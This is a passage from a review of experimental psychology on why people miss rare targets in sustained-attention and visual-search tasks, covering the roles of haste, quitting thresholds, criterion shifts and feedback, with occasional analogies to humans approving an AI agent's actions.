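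These results count against mind-wandering as the main cause of the errors, but students filled in the questionnaire after about four minutes of work, so it cannot show where their attention was just before a particular error. Wilson and colleagues also recognise that errors could lead to thoughts about the task, since a person who keeps pressing for the wrong picture has reason to worry about it.

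The trade-off between speed and accuracy also complicates studies that compare people by error count. Someone with excellent attention who chooses to go fast can score worse than an inattentive person who goes slowly. *Enhancing SART Validity by Statistically Controlling Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Seli, Jonker and colleagues, 2013) proposes statistical corrections for this, which researchers can also apply to data they have already published.

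### Slowing people down and reversing the response

If haste causes the errors, slowing people down should prevent many of them, and several experiments have confirmed this. Wilson and colleagues describe one in which James Head and Helton made people move a mouse pointer towards each stimulus before they could click, which slowed their responses and reduced their errors. In another, Paul Seli and colleagues found that instructions stressing speed or accuracy markedly affected performance.

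A defender of the attention account can reply that a delay also gives a drifting mind time to return to the task. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, tried to remove that opportunity. They showed each digit for only 50 milliseconds, about the shortest time in which people can reliably recognise one, then covered it with a pattern of line segments meant to erase any lingering visual trace. Half the 78 participants could respond immediately. The others had to wait until the pattern's lines became thinner, 450 milliseconds after the digit first appeared.

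Bedi and colleagues also reversed the rule for about half of the people in each condition, so that they pressed only for the 3. The 3s were as rare as before and looked the same.

| Rule | When people could respond | Wrong responses to a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Press for everything except 3 | At once | 38% |
| Press for everything except 3 | After 450 ms | 26% |
| Press only for 3 | At once | about 6% |
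| Press only for 3 | After 450 ms | about 6% |

People who pressed only for the 3 almost never pressed for another digit. Their results are close to what rarity alone would produce in an attentive observer. An observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 4 who used the best criterion for 11% prevalence, with both kinds of error equally bad, would miss about 7% of the 3s and press for 0.6% of the other digits. The much higher error rate under the usual rule must come from something besides the rarity of the 3, and the most obvious difference is the habit of pressing.

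Bedi and colleagues attribute mistaken presses on the 3 to the criterion. They treated the digits that require a press as the signal, so they described people as too lenient, or "trigger happy". If the 3 is the signal instead, the same result means that people demanded too much evidence before holding back. The delay changed the criterion under the usual rule but had no reliable effect on sensitivity.

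A change in the criterion cannot fully explain the errors, however. Sensitivity (d′) averaged 2.7 under the usual rule and more than 4 when people pressed only for the 3, although the digits were identical. In this task, d′ depends on everything between the digit and the key press, so failing to stop a movement lowers it just as failing to see the digit would. Haste doesn't fully explain the errors either, because people who had to wait 450 milliseconds, long enough to recognise the digit and decide, still pressed for about a quarter of the 3s.

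### Whether attention also lapses

Bedi and colleagues conclude that perceptual decoupling is rare in this task, if it happens at all. People missed 6% of 3s under the reversed rule, which is a rough upper limit on lapses in that version. If lapses were equally common under the usual rule, they would explain only about one error in six. Bedi and colleagues doubt the original account's claim that constant pressing makes people drift more, because someone who has to press every 1.15 seconds must keep up with the task, while someone who presses only for the occasional 3 has more freedom to drift.

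In a reply, *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is likely*, Shelat and Giesbrecht (2025) accept that haste and a lenient criterion can explain many commission errors but object to the broader conclusion. They point to a 2008 study in which Jonathan Smallwood and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity during the task. One signal, the P300, appears about 300 milliseconds after a relevant stimulus and is usually larger when a person pays more attention to the stimulus. The P300 was smaller when people wrongly pressed for a target than when they held back. It was also smaller when people said their minds had been elsewhere.

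Shelat and Giesbrecht's other main evidence comes from a 2019 study by Megan deBettencourt and colleagues, who occasionally asked people to recall the colours they had just seen. People remembered fewer colours after an error on a rare trial. The surprise of making an error might have disrupted their memory, so the experimenters ran another version in which a computer monitored response times and tested memory when the pattern suggested a lapse. The computer ran these tests only after common trials, so no commission error came just before them. Memory was still worse during the predicted lapses.

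This is good evidence that attention lapses during the task, but it does not show that lapses cause most of the errors. Shelat and Giesbrecht recommend that researchers rely less on commission errors as a sign of lapses. In an earlier paper, Shelat et al. (2024) note that researchers attribute errors on rare trials to lapses, impulsiveness or a strategy that favours speed.

Researchers who use the task still disagree about what the score means. *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance* (2026), a study of sleep-deprived people on a military exercise, treated commission errors as failures to inhibit a response, because these resemble a soldier's decision whether to shoot. It used missed presses as the measure of vigilance. *Non-linear effects of technological immersion on directed attention restoration* (2026) used the task to measure attention and described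 it as widely considered a gold standard for that purpose.

### Seeing the target and pressing anyway

People usually know when they have made a commission error. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Laura McAvinue and colleagues in which participants were aware of 99.1% of their commission errors. Manly and colleagues observed that people often said "Oops!" right after pressing for a 3, and inferred that they had noticed the digit too late to stop the movement.

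A person who misses a weapon in an X-ray image usually doesn't realise it, although some misses in visual search are also hasty key presses that people correct if given the chance. In a search task, the observer has to look in the right place for long enough to find the target. In the SART, the target appears alone in the middle of the screen, and the observer has to interrupt a habit in time. A clearer display would therefore do little for someone who has already recognised the 3, but a delay or an extra movement before the response can help.

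Recognising the error afterwards helps only if the action can be undone. Pressing for a 3 in a laboratory does no harm, but an approver who realises a moment after clicking "allow" that the command deletes a database may be too late to stop it. The laboratory task also forces a decision every 1.15 seconds, and many of its errors come from that time pressure. An approver can usually take longer, so the error rates in these experiments are not estimates of how often people approve a harmful action by habit.

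## Tools among other objects: why rare targets are missed

Unlike the digits in the SART, the targets that baggage screeners and radiologists look for are hidden in cluttered images. Each image stays up until the expert decides to move on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review of research on how people read medical images. Someone can miss a target in such an image by stopping the search before reaching it, by looking at it without recognising it, or by pressing the wrong key and recognising it a moment later.

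### Luggage in the laboratory

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people do an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants looked at pictures of assorted objects and pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they did not. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

People also answered "absent" faster when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that a run of correct "absent" answers encourages people to give up a little sooner each time, until they stop in less time than it usually takes to find a tool. People learned after each answer whether it was right, and they slowed down after a miss. At 50% prevalence and a 7% miss rate, a person misses a tool about once in every 29 pictures. At 1% prevalence and a 30% miss rate, that happens about once in 333 pictures, so people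 rarely get the feedback that slows them down.

In 2007 Wolfe and a larger group repeated the comparison with X-ray images of packed bags. People missed 20% of the weapons at 50% prevalence and 46% at 2%. False alarms fell as misses rose, so sensitivity hardly changed.

The same group tried seven ways of reducing the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, these included having two people search together, making people answer more slowly and putting several targets in one image. Detection of rare targets improved only when the group inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also increased false alarms.

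### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people often see the rare target, but only after they have started to press "absent". They asked 20 people to look for a tool among 3 to 18 blurred grey pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Each person did 1,400 searches in about 80 minutes: 200 at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Fleck and Mitroff told them to treat the task like airport security and to avoid answering "absent" automatically. Nobody received feedback. Half the participants could press Escape during the next picture to reverse their previous answer.

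| Prevalence | Missed, no chance to correct | Missed before corrections, people who could correct | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers at first missed rare targets as the others did, but they went back and fixed more than half of their misses on the rarest targets. About 94% of all corrections turned a miss into a hit. People without the Escape key also seemed to notice some of their errors. They took 161 milliseconds longer to answer after missing a rare target than just before it, although nobody had told them they were wrong. Answers leading up to a miss were also 231 milliseconds faster than answers leading up to a hit.

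Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves, but their data support a weaker claim. Each group had only ten people, who together saw 200 targets at 2% prevalence. The miss rate after corrections was still higher when targets were rare, at 10% compared with 4%, and a test on ten people per group could easily fail to detect a difference of that size.

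Their false-alarm rates show why signal detection measures cannot settle the question. Without corrections, people raised false alarms on 0.70% of the pictures without a tool at 50% prevalence, 0.22% at 10% and 0.06% at 2%. From these averages, sensitivity (d′) comes out at about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while the criterion (c) rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. Growing caution about reporting a tool could explain this rise, but people were already biased towards "absent" at 50% prevalence, where the best criterion would have been 0 or lower because the instructions implied that misses were the worse error. Hasty key presses and unfinished searches would produce the same bias, because they add misses without adding false alarms. They could also have contributed to the large shift in criterion that Caruso and colleagues found across 62 comparisons.

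Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with three experiments on realistic X-ray images of luggage. The low-prevalence effect persisted both when people could correct their previous answer and when they had to confirm each answer.

The difference probably lies in how hard the targets were to recognise. In Fleck and Mitroff's pictures, each object stood apart on a white background. Objects in an X-ray image overlap, and a weapon may lie at an unfamiliar angle. People who don't recognise the weapon can't correct their error, because they don't know they have made one.

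In *Why do we miss rare targets?* (2008), Rich, Kunar and colleagues compared easy and hard searches using simple shapes. In both, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In the easy search, where the target stood out, the misses seemed to be errors in responding, and making people wait before answering removed the effect. In the hard search, where people had to examine the shapes closely, they seemed to stop looking too early, and the wait did not remove the effect. An undo button or a confirmation step should therefore help more when an approver clicks "allow" on an obviously destructive command than when the command looks harmless until someone reads it carefully.

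### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

Another explanation is that people get faster at whichever answer they give most often, and make more errors as a result. If so, they should rush to answer "present" when nearly every bag contains a weapon. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) tested this with simulated bags at 98% prevalence. False alarms rose, as expected, but people did not answer "present" any faster, and they became much slower to answer "absent". The two answers differ because a person has to find a target before answering "present" but can answer "absent" whenever they decide to stop searching.

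In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence smoothly over 1,000 trials instead of comparing separate blocks. As targets became rarer, the criterion rose and people answered "absent" faster; both effects reversed as targets became more common. Neither sensitivity nor the time people took to find a target varied with prevalence. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes both the criterion for judging each object and the quitting threshold, which determines how long a person searches before answering "absent".

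Their model builds on a 1996 account of search by Marvin Chun and Wolfe:

1. A first glance takes in the whole display at once. Each object gets a level of activation, which is higher if the object stands out or resembles the target.
2. The person attends to the objects with enough activation, one after another.
3. For each object, the person judges whether the evidence that it is a target exceeds the criterion. If it does, they answer "present" and the search ends.
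4. If no object passes, the person continues until they reach the quitting threshold and answers "absent".
5. Correct "absent" answers make the person stop sooner on later displays, and a miss makes them search for longer.

A target in this model can escape in two ways, because the person may never attend to it or may attend to it and reject it. The miss rate is therefore

miss rate = 1 − (share of targets inspected × share of inspected targets recognised)

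The table uses invented figures to show that very different changes can lead to the same miss rate.

| Situation | Targets inspected | Inspected targets recognised | Missed | Share of misses never inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets common | 95% | 95% | 10% | 51% |
| Targets rare, person only stops sooner | 75% | 95% | 29% | 87% |
| Targets rare, person only demands more evidence | 95% | 75% | 29% | 17% |
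| Targets rare, both change | 80% | 90% | 28% | 71% |

Stopping early also reduces false alarms, because a person could mistake any harmless object they inspect for a target. If the chance of that is 0.5% per object, someone who inspects all 18 objects in a display will raise a false alarm on 8.6% of displays without a target, while someone who stops after nine will do so on 4.4%. A person who searches less thoroughly can therefore look more cautious on the usual measures, even if they judge each object as before.

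In the model, a searcher who finds no target always answers "absent". Peltier and Becker regard this as a gap in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information* (2017), because people raise many false alarms when targets are common. Some of these may be guesses, since a person who has found nothing but knows that nearly every display contains a target can reasonably answer "present". The gap matters less when targets are rare, because the sensible guess is then "absent", as in the model.

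### Where people look

Eye tracking can separate the two kinds of miss. Peltier and Becker (2016) called them selection errors, when a person never inspects the target, and identification errors, when a person inspects it but does not recognise it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, report that selection errors made up 76% of the misses in the 2016 experiment when 10% of displays contained a target. People also inspected fewer objects before answering "absent" when targets were rare.

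The remaining 24% show that the judgement of each object matters too. When targets were rare, people looked at harmless objects more briefly and at targets for longer. Peltier and Becker explained this with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence about an object accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "target" or "harmless". If people expect nearly everything to be harmless, they start closer to the "harmless" boundary, so they need less evidence to judge an object harmless and more to judge it a target.

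The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each baggage image as threats become rarer.

*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* tested whether showing people which parts of an image they have skipped reduces misses, as it should if most misses come from unfinished searches. An eye tracker followed each person's gaze and showed them the skipped areas during the search. They did not search more thoroughly, and the low-prevalence effect did not shrink. Telling people that a search is incomplete apparently doesn't persuade them to complete it when they think there is probably nothing to find.

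Michael Hout and colleagues gave more weight to recognition in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015). In some of their four experiments, pictures flashed up one after another and people answered only at the end, so they could not stop early. Half of the trials contained a target, which kept people from habitually answering "absent", but one kind of target was much rarer than the other. People still missed more of the rare kind. In the experiments with eye tracking, they failed to report 12% to 34% of the rare targets they had looked at directly.

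These results fit Peltier and Becker's better than they first appear to. In an ordinary search, people can stop whenever they like, and most misses come from stopping too soon. When Hout and colleagues removed the option to stop early, people still failed to recognize some targets. Similarly, an approver could accept a long, dangerous command after reading only its first line, or after reading all of it without recognizing the danger. Shorter requests would help more with the first kind of mistake than the second.

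### Monitoring without an end

Sonar operators and guards watching video never answer "absent" and move on to the next image. If people missed rare targets mainly because they quit searching early, the effect should be much weaker in this kind of work. Becker and colleagues tested this prediction online with 193 people, who looked for a letter T, or for a letter L, among 24 similar shapes. In the static version, a new display replaced the old one every six seconds, whatever the person did. In the moving version, shapes drifted across the screen continuously for 24 minutes, and people pressed a key only when they saw a target. In both versions, targets appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods.

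People found 48.4% of the targets at 40% prevalence and 43.5% at 10%. The gap was about the same for static and moving displays. They found the fewest, 37.3%, when the targets were both rare and moving. In a second experiment, people searched for a rare target and a more common one at the same time, and the gap was again similar for static and moving displays.

Becker and colleagues propose that when targets are rare, people's activation threshold rises. This threshold is the level of activation an object needs before a person attends to it, so fewer objects qualify. In a static display, the person runs out of qualifying objects sooner and answers "absent" earlier. In a moving display, the threshold determines which passing objects get a closer look. The positions of the detected targets support part of this account. In moving displays, they clustered in the upper middle of the screen, as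 though people held their gaze there and waited for shapes to drift past.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the quitting explanation than its title suggests. With a gap of only five percentage points, a difference between the static and moving gaps would have been hard to detect. The static display stayed up for six seconds even after an "absent" answer, so people had less to gain by quitting early than in the 2005 experiment. Without eye tracking, Becker and colleagues could not rule out that some people watching the moving display had stopped searching or looked away from the screen. A stricter criterion for each object could also explain the results. Becker and colleagues doubt that it explains all the results because so many misses in Peltier and Becker's static displays were selection errors, but nobody had shown that the same is true of moving displays.

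Moving displays also reduced false alarms, from 18.7% to 1.6%. When Becker and colleagues subtracted false alarms from hits, people did slightly better on the moving display than on the static one. Motion may therefore have made people more reluctant to respond, but not made the targets harder to tell apart from other shapes.

Other experiments also indicate that the effect does not depend on quitting, including Paavola and Moore's with fading discs and Baddeley and Colquhoun's with rows of discs. In one experiment in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watched for some targets defined by colour and others defined by orientation. They missed more of the orientation targets in sessions where colour targets were the more common kind. They missed too few colour targets in any session for the experiment to show an effect on those.

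### Wandering minds

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They argue that long runs of displays without a target are boring, so people start thinking about something else and miss the target when it appears. Sixty people recruited online each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls, with the target present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

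People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and Dewis and colleagues attribute most of the low-prevalence effect to this in the majority of their analyses. They compared statistical models of accuracy on displays that contained a target. Models that left out mind wandering fitted far worse than those that included it. The best model included mind wandering but no separate effect of prevalence, and the data supported it 8 to 10 times more strongly than the models that included both. A second measure, based on how well each model would predict new data, barely distinguished the best model from those with both effects.

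However, mind wandering does not explain why people answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. In this experiment, people whose minds had wandered took longer to answer "absent", while those in the 10% group answered faster than those in the 50% group.

The order of events is also uncertain. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, so that people would not report mind wandering just because they had learned of an error. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants slowed down after misses even without feedback, which suggests that people sometimes realise on their own that they have missed something. They might then be more willing to say that their mind was elsewhere. A stronger test would change how often people's minds wander while keeping prevalence the same.

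### Picking the most similar object

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), J. Eric T. Taylor and colleagues apparently removed the effect by changing the instructions. They asked people to pick the object most similar to the target in every display, whether or not it contained a target, a method they called similarity search. In three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, people given the usual instructions showed strong low-prevalence effects. The researchers could not detect the effect in people given the new instruction, although the displays were the same and people had received no training.

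The two-threshold model may explain why this works. Similarity search has no "absent" answer, so people cannot stop by deciding that nothing is there. They also choose by comparison, so an object only has to resemble the target more than its neighbours do, rather than pass a criterion that has risen because targets are rare.

The drawback is that people pick an object from every display, including those with no target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compare this to a false alarm on every empty display, which would bring an airport queue to a halt. They describe an attempt by Gillies and Kosovicheva to solve the problem by having people first pick the most similar object and then say whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect came back in the second step.

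The first step got people to compare the objects, but it did not make them more willing to call one of them a target. An approver could do something similar by picking the riskiest action in a batch of proposals before allowing the rest. The approver would then have to compare the actions at least once, but would still have to decide whether to refuse the riskiest one, and that decision resembles the step where the effect returned.

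## Feedback and rarity: when people flag less and when they flag more

In most search experiments, people become less willing to report a target as targets become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They asked people to pick out members of a category, then made those members scarce. People widened the category to include cases they had earlier left out.

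### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical studies

In the first of seven experiments, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and said whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. That share later fell to 6% for some students and stayed the same for the others. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

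Levari and colleagues then compared the answers to the first 200 dots with those to the last 200. Students who had seen blue dots at a steady rate judged each colour as they had at the start. Students for whom blue dots had become rare called some dots blue that they would earlier have called purple.

In the next four experiments, the effect still appeared when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when blue dots became rare suddenly instead of gradually. It also appeared when the experimenters told people to keep the same idea of blue throughout, even when they paid them to do so. When blue dots became more common instead, people narrowed the category.

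Levari and colleagues got the same result with 800 computer-generated faces, which other people had rated for how threatening they looked. Once threatening faces became rare, participants began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In the last experiment, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who by the end rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

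Reviewing those proposals is much like approving an AI agent's actions, since the reviewer reads a text and allows or refuses what it describes. But the extra rejections fell on borderline proposals, and a reviewer with a wider idea of harm may still approve a harmful command that looks harmless.

Levari and colleagues think the cause is that people judge things by comparison with what they have seen recently. This is reasonable for a shopper who finds no yellow bananas and starts counting speckled ones as ripe, but it may also lead a radiologist who finds no tumours to wrongly count healthy tissue as one.

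### Counting answers or counting errors

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2021) suspected that the contradiction came from trial-level feedback. Wolfe's 2005 tool search told people after each case whether their answer was right, but the dot experiments did not.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person did 600 trials with feedback and 600 without. In both sessions, half of the first 200 dots were blue, and 10% of the remaining 400 were. After blue dots became rarer, people were less likely to call a dot of any given colour blue if they got feedback, but more likely to if they didn't. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed in either session.

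A second experiment, with 48 people, used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made people stricter when rounded shapes became rare. Without feedback, people widened the category only if they did the no-feedback session first. Those who did the feedback session first kept the strict standard they had learned. In related work, fingerprint examiners and people matching unfamiliar faces also became stricter only when they received feedback.

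Lyu and colleagues explain both shifts by what people can keep track of. People can roughly count how often they answer "yes", but they have trouble counting their errors without feedback. The table gives both counts for a person with a sensitivity of 2 who keeps the criterion (c) at 0 throughout.

| Prevalence | "Yes" answers per 1,000 cases | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 79 | 79 |
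| 10% | 227 | 16 | 143 |
| 1% | 166 | 2 | 157 |

Without feedback, a person who said "yes" to half the cases before targets became scarce now says it to fewer than a quarter. If they don't realise that targets are scarcer, they may conclude that their judgment has become too strict and start saying "yes" to doubtful cases. With feedback, the same person learns of nine false alarms for every miss, and the natural correction is to say "yes" less often.

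In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), Schwark, Sandry and colleagues had earlier proposed a more exact rule, that people adjust their criterion until they make about as many misses as false alarms. Under this rule, a person with a sensitivity of 2 would settle on a criterion of about 0.7 at 10% prevalence and miss 39% of targets. At 1% prevalence, they would settle on about 1.5 and miss 68%. The criterion that gives the fewest errors at 1% is 2.3, at which a person would miss 90% of targets, so someone following the rule would move only part of the way towards it.

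If the laxer shift happens because people mistake scarcity for their own strictness, a warning that blue dots will become rarer should prevent it, but it did not in Levari and colleagues' second experiment. Lyu and colleagues reply that people are poor at allowing for base rates even when they know them. Levari and colleagues' own explanation, that people judge by comparison, fits the result better, because knowing that blue dots are rare does not change how a purplish dot looks compared with a run of purple ones.

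Feedback may change more than the criterion. With feedback and few blue dots, people sometimes answered "not blue" even to the bluest dots, which were unambiguous. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people were hurrying, but answers sped up almost as much without feedback (by 27 milliseconds, compared with 31 with feedback), so haste is at best part of the reason.

### Does feedback matter as much in search?

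People sorting dots judge one object at a time, but people searching a display also have to find the object, and they may stop too early. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) tested people searching for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets at 20% and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 people who received no feedback showed neither change reliably, but made more false alarms at 20%. The source is a conference abstract that doesn't give the error rates, and 20% is a high prevalence for this field.

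Other experiments without feedback suggest that people need less encouragement than this to become less willing to flag. In Fleck and Mitroff's tool search, people who could not correct their answers missed more of the rarer tools. Searchers can notice for themselves that display after display seems empty, and the easy response is to stop looking sooner.

Caruso and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis examined the role of feedback across the published literature. On average, searchers' criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence than at prevalence near 50%. The paper reports this as g = −1.80 because it subtracts the low-prevalence value from the value near 50%. If scores follow a bell curve, the average searcher at low prevalence is more cautious about reporting a target than about 96% of searchers at 50%. The difference in sensitivity was only 0.13, which means the average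 searcher at 50% prevalence is more sensitive than about 55% of searchers at low prevalence, almost no difference.

Caruso and colleagues estimate that about 64% of the variation in the criterion results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The shift in a new study would be expected to fall between 0.10 and 3.50 standard deviations, so people should become stricter in nearly any new experiment, but in some the change would be very small.

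Feedback was one source of the variation. The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that told people after each trial whether they were right than in studies that gave no feedback. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be almost nothing or larger than the average effect. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 tests of this kind, 12 of them on the criterion, and found two significant results overall, when chance alone would produce about one. Studies that give feedback may also differ from the others in unrecorded ways.

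The case for an effect of feedback therefore depends mostly on experiments that changed the feedback but kept the task the same. Several support it. Caruso and colleagues describe one in which novices and experts looked for cancerous cells in blood samples, and both groups became stricter with feedback but showed no significant shift without it. In another, people who judged photographs of skin lesions without feedback became slightly laxer when disease was rare. Across these tasks, people clearly widen the category only when they sort simple things such as colours and shapes. In more realistic tasks, withholding feedback usually just keeps people from becoming stricter.

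The other significant factor was how far prevalence fell. Each additional percentage point between the two conditions added 0.054 standard deviations to the shift. At that rate, the shift between 50% and 2% prevalence would be about 1.2 standard deviations larger than the shift between 50% and 25%. Feedback did not detectably change this rate. Whether the searchers were professionals or novices, whether they had a time limit, and what kind of image they searched also made no reliable difference.

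Small studies tended to report substantially larger shifts. Caruso and colleagues related each result to its standard error, which is larger when a study is small, and found a slope of −2.61. A study with a standard error of 0.5 would therefore report a shift about 0.8 larger than a study with a standard error of 0.2. If selective publication explains even part of this pattern, the true average is below 1.80.

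Feedback summaries at the end of each block had no reliable effect on the criterion, but all six comparisons came from a single publication. Caruso and colleagues conclude that experiments with feedback after every trial may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for jobs where people learn late, or never, whether they were right. An approver who allows a harmful action may not find out for days.

### Hazards on the road

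Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested feedback with real scenes. Licensed drivers watched 333-millisecond dashboard camera clips and said whether they had seen a hazard such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. Each hazard clip ended just as the filmed driver began to react, so viewers could not use the driver's braking or swerving as a clue. Half of the clips contained a hazard in one session, and 4% (20 of 500) did in another session on a different day.

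The clip ended before anyone could decide to stop looking, so a lower quitting threshold, one of the two causes in Wolfe and Van Wert's model of search, did not cause people to miss hazards.

Sixteen people took part in each of the first four experiments, which differed mainly in the feedback.

| Feedback | Missed, hazards in 50% of clips | Missed, hazards in 4% of clips | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 4% |
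|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| After every clip, with a chance to change the answer first | 18.0% | 34.1% | 0.24 | 0.90 |

With feedback after every clip, people's miss rate was more than twice as high when hazards were rare. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and their sensitivity did not change significantly. Without feedback, neither the miss rate nor the criterion differed reliably between the session with rare hazards and the one with more frequent hazards.

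People seem to flag less when they are told, clip after clip, that "no hazard" was correct or that "hazard" was wrong. Knowing that hazards were rare was not enough. Kosovicheva and colleagues told everyone in the 4% session that hazards would be rare and showed them their overall accuracy every 60 clips, even in the experiment without feedback on single clips.

When hazards were rare, people who got feedback only on the hazards they missed had a miss rate 14 percentage points lower than people who got feedback after every clip, but only one point lower than people who got no feedback. Feedback on misses alone only ever encourages people to report more, but they rarely receive it. A person who misses a quarter of 20 hazards in 500 clips sees only five messages.

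In the 4% session, people with full feedback made on average about 8 misses and 7 false alarms. That is close to the balance in Schwark and colleagues' proposal, although the same people made about twice as many misses as false alarms at 50% prevalence. People without feedback made about 5 misses, and their average sensitivity and criterion imply about 28 false alarms. Full feedback therefore prevented roughly 21 false alarms but added nearly 3 missed hazards. It did more harm than good if a missed hazard is more than about eight times as serious as a false alarm, as it usually is on the road. This threshold is rough because the figures compare small groups of different people.

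The fourth experiment tested Fleck and Mitroff's explanation by letting people change each answer before they heard whether it was right. They still missed hazards almost twice as often when hazards were rare, so slips of the finger cannot account for much of the effect here.

In their fifth experiment, which compared hazards in 10% and 1% of clips, Kosovicheva and colleagues tested a warning. Half of the 32 participants read that people often miss rare events, that it was important to look for the rare hazards, and that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it." The miss rate rose from 36.6% at 10% prevalence to 56.9% at 1%, and the warning made no significant difference. However, each person saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence, so one miss moved their miss rate by 20 points, and a modest benefit could easily go undetected with 16 people per group. Forewarning also failed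 in Levari and colleagues' work, although the bias there was toward flagging more as targets became rarer.

Drivers get something like feedback, though not a message after every scene. Kosovicheva and colleagues point out that a driver who brakes for nothing usually finds out at once, and that enough of these false alarms may make the driver slower to react to a real hazard. Someone approving an AI agent's actions may be in a similar position, because refusing a harmless action stops the work immediately.

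### Telling people they miss more than they do

If feedback makes people flag less because it shows them mostly false alarms, feedback that exaggerates their misses should make them flag more. Schwark and colleagues tested this in a letter search with rare targets. On 20% of the displays without a target, the researchers told people they had missed one. People then found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms. The experiment also awarded points for right answers and deducted them for wrong ones, so the false feedback was not the only influence on how readily people reported a target.

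Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) tested feedback without points in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a tumour that the researchers had added to a healthy image. After each block of trials, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. A second group read that they were missing about 16%, and a third received no feedback.

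The group given bad news about their misses missed fewer cancers than the group without feedback, by 1.6 standard deviations, but raised more false alarms, by 1.3. Their sensitivity did not differ reliably from that of the other groups. They also took longer to judge an image clear. Good news had no measurable effect. Because the messages came only at the end of a block, the result suggests that a summary can shift people's criterion for flagging if it contains alarming news about their misses.

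In breast screening, each extra false alarm means another woman is recalled for tests she does not need. Kunar and colleagues therefore tried to keep both errors low by telling a new group that their misses and false alarms were both much worse than average. False alarms still rose, by about one standard deviation, and this time misses did not fall reliably. People can reduce both kinds of error together only by distinguishing cancers from healthy tissue more accurately, which the messages did not help them do.

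Attempts to motivate people without giving them false figures had mixed results. In Kunar and colleagues' letter search, people who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer rare targets and had higher sensitivity. The same pledge had no effect on people who searched mammograms. People who read an emotive passage about the dangers of misdiagnosis missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral passage, with no detectable rise in false alarms. But they also had a lower criterion, which should produce some extra false alarms, and with 20 people in each group a small rise could go unnoticed.

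The warning about road hazards did not work, and this appeal may have worked because the mammograms stayed on the screen. People who read the emotive passage spent longer on images without a cancer, but nobody could spend longer on a road clip that lasted a third of a second. A request to approve an action also stays on the screen, so people can take longer over it.

Lyu and colleagues doubt that false feedback would keep its effect once people knew it was unreliable. Kunar and colleagues chose plausible figures, but they did not ask participants whether they believed them and do not know what would happen if the figures were two or three times the true rate. Schwark and colleagues acknowledged that deceiving people may be unethical. For medical imaging, Lyu and colleagues suggest an honest alternative, which is to mix a limited number of cases with known answers into a specialist's work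 and tell the specialist immediately whether each answer was right. The extra cases would add to the workload, and Lyu and colleagues note that nobody knew how people respond to feedback on only some of their decisions.

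## Searching for several kinds of target when some are rarer

Most of the experiments described so far had a single kind of target. Baggage screeners look for guns, knives and explosives, but also for oversized bottles and forgotten penknives, which are much more common. Targets overall can therefore be fairly common even when one kind, often the most dangerous, almost never appears.

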